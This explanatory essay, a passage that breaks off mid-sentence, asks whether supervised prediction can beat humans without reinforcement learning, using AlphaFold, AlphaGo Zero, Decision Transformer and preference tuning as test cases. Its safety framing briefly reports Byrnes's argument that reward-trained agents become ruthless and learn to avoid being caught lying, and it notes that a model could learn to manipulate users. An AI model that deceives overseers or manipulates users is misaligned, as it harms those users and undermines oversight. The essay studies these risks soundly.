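# Superhuman performance from supervised prediction without reinforcement learning

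## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Machine learning has produced programs that do some tasks better than any person. Many of the best-known ones play games and learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts to score higher. Other programs did better than people, or than the best methods people had built, after training only to predict recorded answers, without ever receiving a score for the results of their own actions.

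Two DeepMind systems show the contrast between supervised prediction and reinforcement learning. AlphaFold takes the sequence of amino acids that make up a protein and predicts the shape into which the chain folds. It learned mainly from proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured. The training procedure compared each predicted shape with the measured one and made small changes to the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The model's predictions had no effect on the proteins themselves. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without records of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that it started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, receiving a reward of +1 for each win and −1 for each loss. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee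 Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 100 games to 0.

The difference matters for an old question in AI safety. Some researchers proposed building systems that only answer questions ("oracle AI") or only compute results for a person to use ("tool AI"), so that the system never acts on the world for its own ends. Others doubted that such a system could be powerful enough to compete with one that acts. A predictor that beats people at something hard is evidence about whether they were right.

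### Terms

Supervised prediction means training a model to match recorded answers, called labels, in a dataset that the model's outputs do not change. For AlphaFold, the input is a protein's sequence and the label is its measured shape. The first and longest stage of training a language model is also supervised prediction. The input is a stretch of text, and the label is the word, or piece of a word, that came next. Researchers call this next-token prediction.

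Outcome-directed training scores the results of a model's own outputs and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Its standard form is reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, adapting its behaviour from its experience of interacting with its environment.

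It is easy to confuse the two, because AlphaGo Zero's network also learns by matching targets. Its training minimises

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the network's forecast of who will win, $z$ is who did win, $p$ holds the probabilities that the network gives to each move, and $\pi$ holds the probabilities that come out of a look-ahead search. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. Taken alone, this is a formula for prediction. But $z$ and $\pi$ come from games that the program has just played, and the search usually picks stronger moves than the network's first guesses. The network shifts towards those moves, the program plays better games, and the better games supply new targets. A protein in a crystal keeps its shape however good AlphaFold becomes. So the test is whether the model's outputs alter the data (some training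 methods fall in between), and the form of the loss function settles nothing.

Labels differ in their source. A measured label comes from observing the world, such as the temperature a weather station recorded the next day. An engine label is the output of another program, such as a chess engine's estimate of how good a move is. A human label is a person's choice or writing, such as the move a club player made.

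A label written by a person may record a measurement rather than that person's judgment. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines a language model that has learned from old astronomical records. If asked where Venus will be on a certain date, the model should give the answer that people of the time would have given. If asked to complete the line "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it might give a better answer, because the line reports an observation, and predicting it well requires predicting the planet's actual position. Cunningham presented this as a hypothetical and knew of no clear real case in which a language model had done it.

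A demonstrator is a person or program whose outputs serve as labels. Researchers in imitation learning usually say "expert", and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use that term for groups and algorithms as well as individual people. "Demonstrator" is a safer word here because some of the players who supplied chess data were not very good. Measured labels, such as the shape of a folded protein, have no demonstrator because they don't come from anyone performing the prediction task.

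Agency is choosing actions for their expected results over more than one step. A Go program that gives up stones now to win territory thirty moves later has agency within the game. A weather model that outputs "rain on Tuesday" does not, because it doesn't choose its output to bring about a result. Agency is a property of the finished system, while outcome-directed training is a way of making one, and either can occur without the other. An advertising program that is rewarded for each click and treats each page view as a separate decision learns from outcomes but hardly plans at all. A model trained without rewards to imitate people who plan may well output actions that fit a plan.

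### The four-step argument

The argument that these systems put under pressure runs:

1. A model that learns from human output can do no better than humans.
2. Going further therefore takes outcome-directed training.
3. Such training produces agents that pursue goals.
4. So superhuman ability and dangerous agency arrive together.

Steps 1 and 2 have support from people who build these systems. Silver and colleagues wrote in the AlphaGo Zero paper that expert data "may impose a ceiling", and that reinforcement learning could in principle exceed human capabilities. DeepMind (2017) described the program as a step towards the long-standing ambition of superhuman performance with no human input. Eight years later Silver and Sutton extended the point to language models, writing that imitating humans, in isolation, "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important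 topics. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a program for formal mathematics. It started with around a hundred thousand human-written proofs and generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning before reaching medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) carries the argument through to step 4. He asks how an AI could do something like found and grow a company over years, which random actions would never achieve, and he claims that only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation of skilled humans, which he thinks gives today's language models almost all of their ability. The other is what he calls consequentialism, which means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. This is close to agency as defined above. He thinks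 only consequentialism can take a system far beyond human data. He also thinks that, unless programmers find a way to prevent it, such algorithms make even mild objectives ruthless, turning "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

Byrnes's position differs from the four-line version, so different evidence would count against it. He accepts that a language model can go a small step past what people have done, and denies only that imitation can take it arbitrarily far. He is also not worried by ruthless programs that play chess or design chips. A chess model somewhat stronger than the players it learned from would therefore refute step 1 as worded, but not Byrnes's position.

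A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that people invented writing and science, so a good enough imitator of people should also be able to invent things. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory (a branch of mathematics), but cannot imitate the change between the two in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from its training data. His claim is about learning that continues for years, so success at a fixed task like predicting protein shapes has little bearing on it.

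### The imitation ceiling

The supposed limit in step 1 is the imitation ceiling, the idea that a model that learns from human outputs cannot do better than the humans who produced them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat a similar limit as part of the design, since imitation learning aims to replicate the expert and not, in general, to find better solutions.

In one idealised setting the ceiling is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ demonstrators. Demonstrator $i$ answers an input $x$ with answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$, and every input goes to a demonstrator picked at random. A model that fits the pooled data perfectly ends up with the average,

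$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x).$$

Let $R(f)$ be the average score that the answers of $f$ earn. The score of an average is the average of the scores, so

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

If three players' moves would earn 50, 60 and 70 on some scale, a perfect imitator of all three earns 60 on average. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model scores higher than every demonstrator in its training data, which is the case the theorem excludes.

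Ordinary practice breaks some of the proof's assumptions. One is that the model picks its answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output, and near zero the model always picks that output. Low temperature then works like a majority vote among the demonstrators, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this vote can outperform every individual demonstrator. The theorem also assumes that all demonstrators answer the same kinds of input. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption because, for example, lawyers comment on law more often than cryptographers do. A model that learns from both can answer legal questions like a lawyer and questions about codes like a cryptographer, while neither person could do both. So step 1 is false as a general law, and whether a given model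 outperforms its demonstrators depends on how their errors and knowledge are distributed.

"Human level" is also vaguer than step 1 makes it sound. Cunningham separates four standards, each of which compares the computer's error with a different human error:

- the average of the errors that individual people make
- the error of people's averaged answer
- the error of the best single person
- the error of whichever person happens to do best on each question

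He thinks that imitation, by cancelling noise and pooling expertise, can easily meet every standard except the hardest, which compares the model with the best person on each question. Meeting that standard would take something more, such as combining facts that no single person holds or finding a regularity that people had missed. Transcendence requires a model to outperform its best single demonstrator, who may be weak. A model that learned from beginners' chess games and came to play like a decent club player would have transcended its demonstrators but would still lose to many people.

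### Which step each kind of case attacks

Models that learn from weaker players' chess games are a direct challenge to step 1, because every label comes from a human. Models that predict text are a less clear challenge, because the text people write also contains measurements.

Protein and weather models don't contradict step 1, because they learn from measured labels, with no human demonstrator to set a cap. They are evidence against step 2, the claim that going further takes outcome-directed training. Part of Silver and Sutton's own reasoning also supports this objection. They argue that reinforcement learning hits a ceiling too when the reward is a human rater's opinion of an action, given before anyone has seen the consequences, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. If the ceiling comes from the human source of the signal, and signals from the world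 remove it, then recorded facts about the world might also remove it without any reward. Silver and Sutton think that a system has to engage with the world actively. They say that a machine that had learned only the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits, and that getting past that took hypotheses and experiments. But for proteins and weather, people had already made the observations, so these cases don't show what happens when the useful records run out and something has to choose what to observe next.

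Chess models that learn from engine labels are also relevant to step 2. They receive no reward, but the engine they learn from is already stronger than any human, and their training doesn't explain where its strength came from. They are therefore good evidence that prediction can pass on superhuman ability, but weaker evidence about how that ability first arises.

These systems can show that a step before step 3 fails for the tasks in question, so that step 4 no longer follows for those tasks. They do not test step 3 itself, because a protein model that pursues no goals is not evidence about what reward training produces.

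### The rival thesis in two parts

One experiment in the AlphaGo Zero paper shows why the opposing view should be split into separate claims about reward and data. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture, to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player still defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. The two networks differed in their data as well as in the use of reward, since one learned from human moves and the other from search-improved moves in its own games. We therefore can't tell from this result how much of the gap came from the reward and how much from better examples.

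The rival thesis accordingly makes one claim about data and another about agency:

- **Sufficiency:** for any task, supervised prediction on rich enough non-human data produces a model that surpasses humans.
- **Non-necessity:** a system can surpass humans at a task without reward-seeking agency, that is, without outcome-directed training and without choosing actions for their results.

One good case is enough to establish non-necessity, because the claim is only that such a system can exist. Read loosely, the claim was settled long ago. Cunningham dates machines' superiority at arithmetic to 1642, the year of Pascal's mechanical calculator. A calculator doesn't learn, but he also cites research going back to the 1950s in which simple linear regressions, which do learn from data, beat experts at clinical judgements using a handful of cues. The claim becomes interesting for tasks that people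 thought were hard. Even then, a case establishes non-necessity only for its own task. Someone who holds step 2 can reply that running a company requires agency even though predicting protein shapes never did.

The sufficiency claim covers every task with rich enough data, so no number of successes can prove it. Prediction could beat people in ten domains and fail to do so in an eleventh with equally rich data. Successes in very different domains should still raise confidence somewhat. A single clear failure would refute the claim, but only if everyone agreed that the data were rich. If "rich enough" just means "enough for the model to beat people", the claim is empty, because every failure shows only that the data were too poor. Testing the claim therefore requires defining richness before the result is known, for example by how many examples there are and how much of the range of situations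 they cover.

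## How to tell whether a result was reached without reward

Anyone who offers a system as proof of superhuman performance without reward should be able to answer four questions about it:

1. Who or what did it beat: unaided people, expert teams, or a program that people wrote?
2. Where did its labels come from: measurement, an engine, or people?
3. Did training score the system's own outputs by their results and feed the scores back?
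4. What did the builders add when they used it, such as search, picking the best of many outputs, or a low temperature?

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to predict the next action in recordings of Atari play. On Breakout, the model scored 267.5 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100. It never received a reward for its own actions, so the result at first looks like a clear success and makes a good test case.

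### Check 1: who or what the system beat

The Breakout score is an average over three training runs with a spread of 97.5, so even a run well below the average beat the professional. Chen and colleagues also tested three other games. The model scored 106.1 on Pong, roughly level with the professional, but only 15.4 on Qbert and 2.5 on Seaquest. Its superhuman play at Breakout therefore doesn't extend to Atari games in general.

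Comparing a program only with other programs can also hide how far it is from human performance. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on its own successful reasoning. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 72.5%, about the same as the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times its size, while people score 89%.

In fields where programs overtook unaided people long ago, a program is a harder opponent than a person. An expert team is also harder to beat than one person, since its members can share knowledge and use instruments and software. It also matters whether both sides had the same information and time. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that the expert in imitation learning is sometimes a slow algorithm, and that a model trained to imitate it can handle problems far too large for the algorithm itself. On those problems the model wins because only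 it can finish, which is useful but doesn't mean that its answers are better.

### Check 2: where the labels came from

The Breakout labels came from DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. The training set held 500,000 of the 50 million steps recorded during DQN's training. The new model therefore learned to predict actions that DQN had found through trial and error for reward. Chen and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to copy DQN's actions with no information about scores. It averaged 138.9 on Breakout, so imitating a reward-trained program was enough to outscore the professional.

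The usual mistake at this check is to trace the labels back only one step. If they come from an engine, as with the chess models that learn from Stockfish's evaluations, it also matters how the engine became strong. Measured labels can be mixed with other data, as when AlphaFold trained partly on its own predictions. Human labels may have been filtered. A collection of chess games that keeps only the winners' moves contains information about results, even though a person chose every move.

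### Check 3: whether results fed back into training

Let $p_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to output $y$ for input $x$. Supervised prediction minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log p_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

where $D$ is a fixed dataset. The loss is low when the model gives the recorded answers a high probability. Outcome-directed training maximises

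$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[R(x,y)\big],$$

where $y$ is now an output that the model has just produced and $R(x,y)$ is the score for its result.

The two objectives look quite different, but their gradients (the directions in which training moves the parameters) are close relatives. For a single input $x$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y|x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y|x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

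The second equality uses the fact that $\nabla\log p = \nabla p / p$. A supervised step on the example $(x,y)$ follows $\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)$, so a reward step is a supervised step on the model's own output, multiplied by the score. If $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the failures drop out:

$$\nabla J = P(\text{success})\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)\,\big|\,\text{success}\big].$$

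This is likelihood training on the model's own successful outputs. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) remark that most reinforcement learning for language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained writes the answers.

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It gives the right answer, 408, a probability of 25%, and it gives 398 a probability of 50% and 418 a probability of 25%. It then produces four answers, 398, 418, 408 and 398, and a checker that redoes the sum gives them rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The average over the four samples is

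$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(0 + 0 + \nabla\log p_\theta(408) + 0\big) = \tfrac{1}{4}\nabla\log p_\theta(408).$$

A supervised step on a dataset that lists 408 as the label follows $\nabla\log p_\theta(408)$, which points in the same direction as the reward step but is four times as long. Suppose the model stores one adjustable score per answer, converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, and takes a step of size 1. The supervised step raises the probability of 408 from 25% to about 52%, and the reward step raises it to about 31%. Discarding the three failures and averaging over the one success also gives 52%.

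The choice of divisor slightly changes the training objective. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the number of samples maximises the probability of a correct answer, while dividing by the number of successes maximises approximately the logarithm of that probability, which gives more weight to questions the model rarely gets right. *ANCORA* (2026) calculates that when one try in eight succeeds, dividing by successes gives that success eight times the weight that dividing by samples does. Under either objective, the best possible model puts all its probability on correct answers.

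As with AlphaGo Zero, the loss formula doesn't show whether reward was used. That depends on how 408 got into the training data. A dataset that lists 408 would have listed it whatever the model produced, whereas in the reward version 408 was there because the model happened to produce it. The chance that all four samples miss is $0.75^4$, or about 32%, and in that case the model learns nothing from the question. Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of the algorithm helps if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. After a successful update, the model also produces 408 more often, which changes the next batch of data. A practical test is to ask whether, if the model had produced different outputs during training, their scores would have pushed it towards different answers.

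A method's name is a poor guide to whether it should count as reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) rewrites ordinary supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 only when the model's output exactly matches the recorded answer, and each match is weighted by $1/p_\theta(y|x)$ to offset its rarity. In the multiplication example, the model outputs 408 a quarter of the time and each match counts four times, so the average step is exactly the supervised one. *SanSi* (2026) describes a reward for choosing among listed options whose average update follows half the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error. In three runs, the reward-trained model got 71.6% to 71.7% of answers right and the supervised one got 71.3% to 72.6%. In both cases the recorded answer determines the score of every possible output, so the reward adds no information to the dataset, and it seems fair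 to count such training as prediction.

The multiplication example would also be a case of this kind if the checker only looked up 408 in a list. But when the model also writes out its working, a reward for reaching 408 selects among workings the model invented, because nobody recorded the right one. The test therefore applies separately to each part of an output.

Feeding a model's outputs back into training is also not enough to make the training outcome-directed, because scores can influence what the model learns to produce only if they differ between outputs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, analyse a form of self-play fine-tuning in which every update includes the model's own samples. Each sample in effect gets the same reward, so the samples' contributions cancel on average, and the expected update equals that of plain supervised fine-tuning.

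Researchers can introduce a weaker kind of feedback when they choose a model's settings based on how well it performs. Chen and colleagues trained models to copy only the best-scoring 10%, 25% or 40% of recorded play, and observed that the only way to find the best cutoff is to run the trained models and compare their scores. Choosing the cutoff this way uses outcomes, but a handful of such choices provides far less information than a reward for every game.

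### Check 4: what the builders added at the time of use

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes running a robot from training it. While the robot runs, new observations can change its next action even though its parameters stay fixed. Similarly, a system that wasn't trained to optimise outcomes can still optimise them when it runs, for example by searching through sequences of moves and playing the one with the best predicted result.

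Picking the best of many outputs is a simpler addition with a large effect. The model in the multiplication example is right 25% of the time, but with four tries and a checker that recognises the right answer, the whole system is right about 68% of the time. Reporting only the 68% credits the model with the checker's contribution. Lowering the temperature requires no checker and adds no information about results. It helps only when the most probable answer is good. At a temperature near zero, the model in the example would give its most probable answer, 398, every time.

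The Atari model used no search, but its builders gave it a target score. The target may explain why it scored 267.5 on Breakout while plain copying scored 138.9. The size of that gap is uncertain because each method had three runs and the scores varied widely.

### Borderline methods

Several common methods combine a supervised loss with some information about results. The table classifies them by what happens during training.

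| Method | What the model learns to match or prefer | Do scores of its own outputs feed back? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a stronger system | The stronger system's answers or probabilities | No | Supervised prediction; how the stronger system learned is a separate question |
| Fine-tuning on its own filtered successes | Its own outputs that passed a check | Yes | Outcome-directed |
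| Fine-tuning on others' filtered successes | Recorded outputs that passed a check | No | Supervised prediction on data selected by outcome |
| Decision Transformer | Recorded actions, given the score that followed | No | Supervised prediction on data that includes rewards |
| Upside-down reinforcement learning, with the agent acting | Actions from its own best episodes | Yes | Outcome-directed |
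| Training on multi-step forecasts | Later measurements | No | Supervised prediction |
| Preference tuning on a fixed set of its own answers | The answer that people preferred in each pair | Yes, in one round | Outcome-directed |

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain that an imitator is trained only on the action the expert took, while in distillation the student is trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which also show how close the second choice came. These labels contain more detail, but the student's own outputs still have no effect on them.

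Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning for each question, kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. Every update used an ordinary supervised loss, but they show that the filter acts as a 0-or-1 reward because it discards the gradient from every failed attempt. The model therefore learns nothing from its failures and stops improving when it can't solve any new questions. To fix this, they showed the model the right answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. Although filtering resembles a reward, *Agent Q* (2024) reports that filtering methods tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning at generating text, particularly for reasoning.

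If other people or programs produced the successes, the model's own outputs play no part. Outcomes still shape the result. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such training maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. One way to see this is to let $q$ be the source of the recorded outputs and to use the inequality $z \ge 1 + \log z$ with $z = p_\theta/q$. For rewards that are never negative,

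$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[R(x,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[R(x,y)\log p_\theta(y|x)\big] + c,$$

where $c$ does not depend on the model. Raising the likelihood of recorded successes raises a floor under the reward that the model would earn if it acted.

Decision Transformer conditions its actions on a desired return, which is the total reward from some moment onwards. In training, it learns to predict each recorded action from the earlier returns, situations and actions, together with the current situation and the return that followed. In use, a person enters a high return and the model outputs the actions that tended to go with it. Chen and colleagues trained one such model on random walks through a small network of points, and it could then produce shortest paths without having seen expert examples.

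This looks like optimisation, but the model is answering a question about the records. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the difference with a gambling game. One action always pays 1. Another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. The recorded players chose at random, and among the rounds that paid exactly 1, two-thirds came from the safe action and one-third from lucky gambles. A model that someone asks for a return of 1 copies those proportions and earns

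$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

on average, when it could have had 1 every time. More data would not help, because the model correctly predicts what successful players did. When actions have certain results, luck can't mislead it, and *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) finds that the method can then recover the best way of acting. It also finds that the method can't in general join the good parts of different recorded attempts into a better whole, even with unlimited data.

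Upside-down reinforcement learning makes the same kind of prediction as Decision Transformer, but in a loop where the agent generates its own training data. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making reward an input to the model instead of something it predicts. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019), the agent starts with random actions, keeps its best episodes and trains on them. It then receives a command to score about as well as those episodes or somewhat better, and acts again. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as "based purely on supervised learning". This is true of its loss, but the agent selects its training episodes by score, so the training is outcome-directed. The paper also applies the method to fixed recordings, and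 in that setting it belongs in the same category as Decision Transformer.

Training a weather model on multi-step forecasts is still supervised prediction. The model may forecast a day ahead in four six-hour steps, using each forecast as the input to the next, and training compares all four with the recorded weather. The model's outputs change its later inputs, and training may make the first forecast slightly worse in order to improve the fourth, but the recorded weather stays the same whatever the model predicts.

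**Preference tuning.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model then trains for a high score from the second. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the last two stages with a single loss on the fixed set of pairs:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

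Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before tuning, $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss has the form of a classification loss, and Rafailov and colleagues call the method free of reinforcement learning, but they also prove that it optimises the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the starting model wrote the answers, the method fits the definition of outcome-directed training, because people scored the model's outputs and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. The outcome is a narrow one, since it is a person's opinion of a text. When the pairs come from a public dataset of other models' answers, the method is closer to fine-tuning on others' filtered successes.

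Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, tuning on fixed pairs and tuning on fresh scored answers lead to the same model. In practice, tuning on fresh answers usually produces a better model. They find most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often easier to learn than producing one, and that training a judge first and then tuning on the answers it scores takes advantage of this.

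### Two claims that are easy to confuse

"Supervised" describes how one stage of training worked. The claim that a whole pipeline is free of outcome optimisation is much broader, because it also covers the source of the labels, the selection of the data, every other training stage and any search at the time of use. The Breakout model's training was supervised, but its pipeline included outcome optimisation because the model learned from the actions of DQN, an agent trained with rewards.

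A predictor that works only because a reward-trained agent came first doesn't support the argument that society could have superhuman tools without ever building such agents. Someone had to build and run that agent, so any danger in doing so has already arisen. The Breakout result therefore gives the argument no support, though a system that learned from measurements alone would give it some.

A claim about the pressures on one particular model requires less, because it concerns only the rewards that model received. Suppose a developer says that a question-answering system has no trained tendency to manipulate its users, because its answers were never scored on what users did next. This premise can be true even if a teacher earlier in the history was trained with reward, but it has to hold for every stage of the system's own training. A language model that learned by next-token prediction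 and then went through preference tuning on users' ratings does not satisfy it. Even if the premise is true, the system could have learned to manipulate by copying a demonstrator that does, so the developer would still have to examine the labels.

The word "anywhere" in the larger claim needs a limit. Nearly all human labels owe something to trial and error, since chess players learn from their losses and engineers write down the designs that worked. If that counted as reward, almost no model that learned from people would qualify. For the argument about avoiding reward-trained agents, it makes sense to count only optimisation by machines, because the danger comes from building machines that pursue results.

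## Protein structure prediction from laboratory measurements

Unlike the Breakout model's labels, AlphaFold 2's did not come from a program trained with reinforcement learning. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a blind test in 2020, which measured precisely how far it outperformed other methods. Comparing it with people is harder because nobody can work out a protein's shape in their head.

### Why the shape is hard to predict

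A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biochemists call residues. If each residue in a chain of 100 could point in only three directions, the chain could take $3^{100}$ shapes, or about $5\times10^{47}$, far too many to try one by one. A laboratory can measure the shape, for example by crystallising the protein and recording how it scatters X-rays, but a single structure takes months to years of work, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). By 2021, laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

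One way to predict a protein's structure is to simulate the forces between its atoms. This takes too much computation even for moderately sized proteins, and accurate models of the forces are hard to build. The other way is to compare the protein with its relatives. Many species have versions of the same protein, and these usually fold into similar shapes even though their sequences differ. Researchers line up the sequences so that matching residues share a column, which gives a multiple sequence alignment.

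An alignment contains clues about which residues touch. Suppose two positions touch in the folded protein and hold opposite charges, which attract each other. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may fold badly until a second mutation reverses the other. In an alignment of such proteins, half the sequences might have a positive charge at the first position and a negative one at the second, while the other half have the reverse. Each position is then positive half the time, so if the two changed independently, a quarter of the sequences would have two positive charges. None do. A correlation like this suggests that the positions are close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. (It can also arise indirectly, when both positions touch a third.)

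AlphaFold 2 searches several sequence databases to build its alignments. The largest, which DeepMind's collaborators made for the purpose, covers 2.2 billion protein sequences in about 66 million families. No person composed these sequences, but they contain information about outcomes, because an organism whose proteins fail to fold tends to leave fewer descendants. A sequence database therefore resembles a collection of filtered successes. The objection to the Breakout model doesn't apply here, because natural selection did the filtering, not a machine.

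### From sequence to coordinates

The network receives the protein's sequence, the alignment and, where they exist, a few measured structures of related proteins, called templates. Its first part, the Evoformer, has 48 blocks in series that work on two tables. One table has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues and comes to hold information about their relative positions. Each block uses correlations between columns of the alignment to update the pair table, and uses the pair table to influence which columns it compares.

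Each block also makes the entries of the pair table more consistent. If residues 10 and 40 are 6 Å apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and residues 40 and 75 are also 6 Å apart, then residues 10 and 75 can't be more than 12 Å apart. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the two other sides of every triangle that the pair belongs to. This design makes this distance limit easy to learn, though the network doesn't enforce it.

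The second part, the structure module, converts the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid body with its own position and orientation. All the residues start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them step by step. Neighbours in the chain don't have to stay joined during this process, so the module can correct one region without moving the rest. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an additional input, a procedure that Jumper and colleagues call recycling. They tracked the intermediate structures and found that the prediction for one protein, LmrP, reached its final shape within the first few blocks, while the prediction for a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 changed shape several times and needed nearly all of the blocks.

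Training compares the predicted atoms with the measured ones from the viewpoint of each residue in turn. Let residue $k$ have orientation $R_k$ and position $t_k$, let $x_i$ be the position of atom $i$, and let a star mark the measured values. Leaving out some scaling details, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N_{\text{frames}}N_{\text{atoms}}}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\min\!\Big(d_{\max},\ \big\lVert R_k^{-1}(x_i-t_k) - R_k^{*\,-1}(x_i^{*}-t_k^{*})\big\rVert\Big).$$

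The expression $R_k^{-1}(x_i-t_k)$ gives the position of atom $i$ in residue $k$'s local coordinate frame. The cap $d_{\max}$ stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. The loss uses these local positions instead of distances between atoms mainly to capture handedness. A protein and its mirror image have the same distances between atoms, but in the mirror image an atom that belongs on a residue's left appears on its right, which increases the loss.

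The network also predicts its own accuracy for each residue, on a scale from 0 to 100. This score, called pLDDT, estimates how well the distances between that residue and its neighbours will match the measured ones. The network learns to predict it by supervised training too, because the actual score can be calculated from the measured structure. On 10,795 protein chains whose structures appeared after the training data ended, a chain's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual score.

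To predict a structure, Jumper and colleagues ran five trained versions of the system and kept the output with the highest predicted confidence. This is a form of picking the best of several outputs, but it relies on the network's own estimate and uses no outside information about the right answer.

### Training, and the stage that uses the model's own predictions

The labels came from measured structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by 30 April 2018. The main training stage used about 10 million samples, each a stretch of up to 256 residues, and took roughly a week. A further stage with longer stretches took about four days.

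Jumper and colleagues then added a step called self-distillation. They used a first trained model to predict structures for 355,993 unlabeled sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new model from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the measured structures. They gave the new model cropped proteins and smaller alignments, so it had to reproduce the first model's predictions from less information. Self-distillation considerably improved the new model's accuracy.

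The step resembles the outcome-directed method of Zelikman and colleagues, but their filter compared each answer with a known correct one. AlphaFold's filter used only the first model's estimate of its own accuracy, and nobody checked whether the predicted shapes were right. The filter also chose which proteins to include, not which of several shapes to keep for the same protein, so training never made one shape more likely than another because it had scored better.

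The confidence score is learned, like the preference model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Jumper and colleagues did not use it as a reward. They ran a single round, and the new model's outputs never changed its own training data. The process would have been reinforcement learning if training had repeatedly produced several shapes for each protein and rewarded the one with the highest confidence score. They also report that the architecture can reach high accuracy from the Protein Data Bank alone, so this classification matters little.

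### The blind test

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they have solved but not made public, or are about to solve. Entrants typically have three weeks to return their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who served as assessors in 2020, describe the contest as doubly blind in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

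A common measure of error lays the predicted structure over the measured one and takes the root mean square of the distances between matching atoms. Jumper and colleagues used the central carbon atom of each residue and left out the worst-fitting 5%. CASP's own main score, GDT, is the average of four percentages, as *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* sets out:

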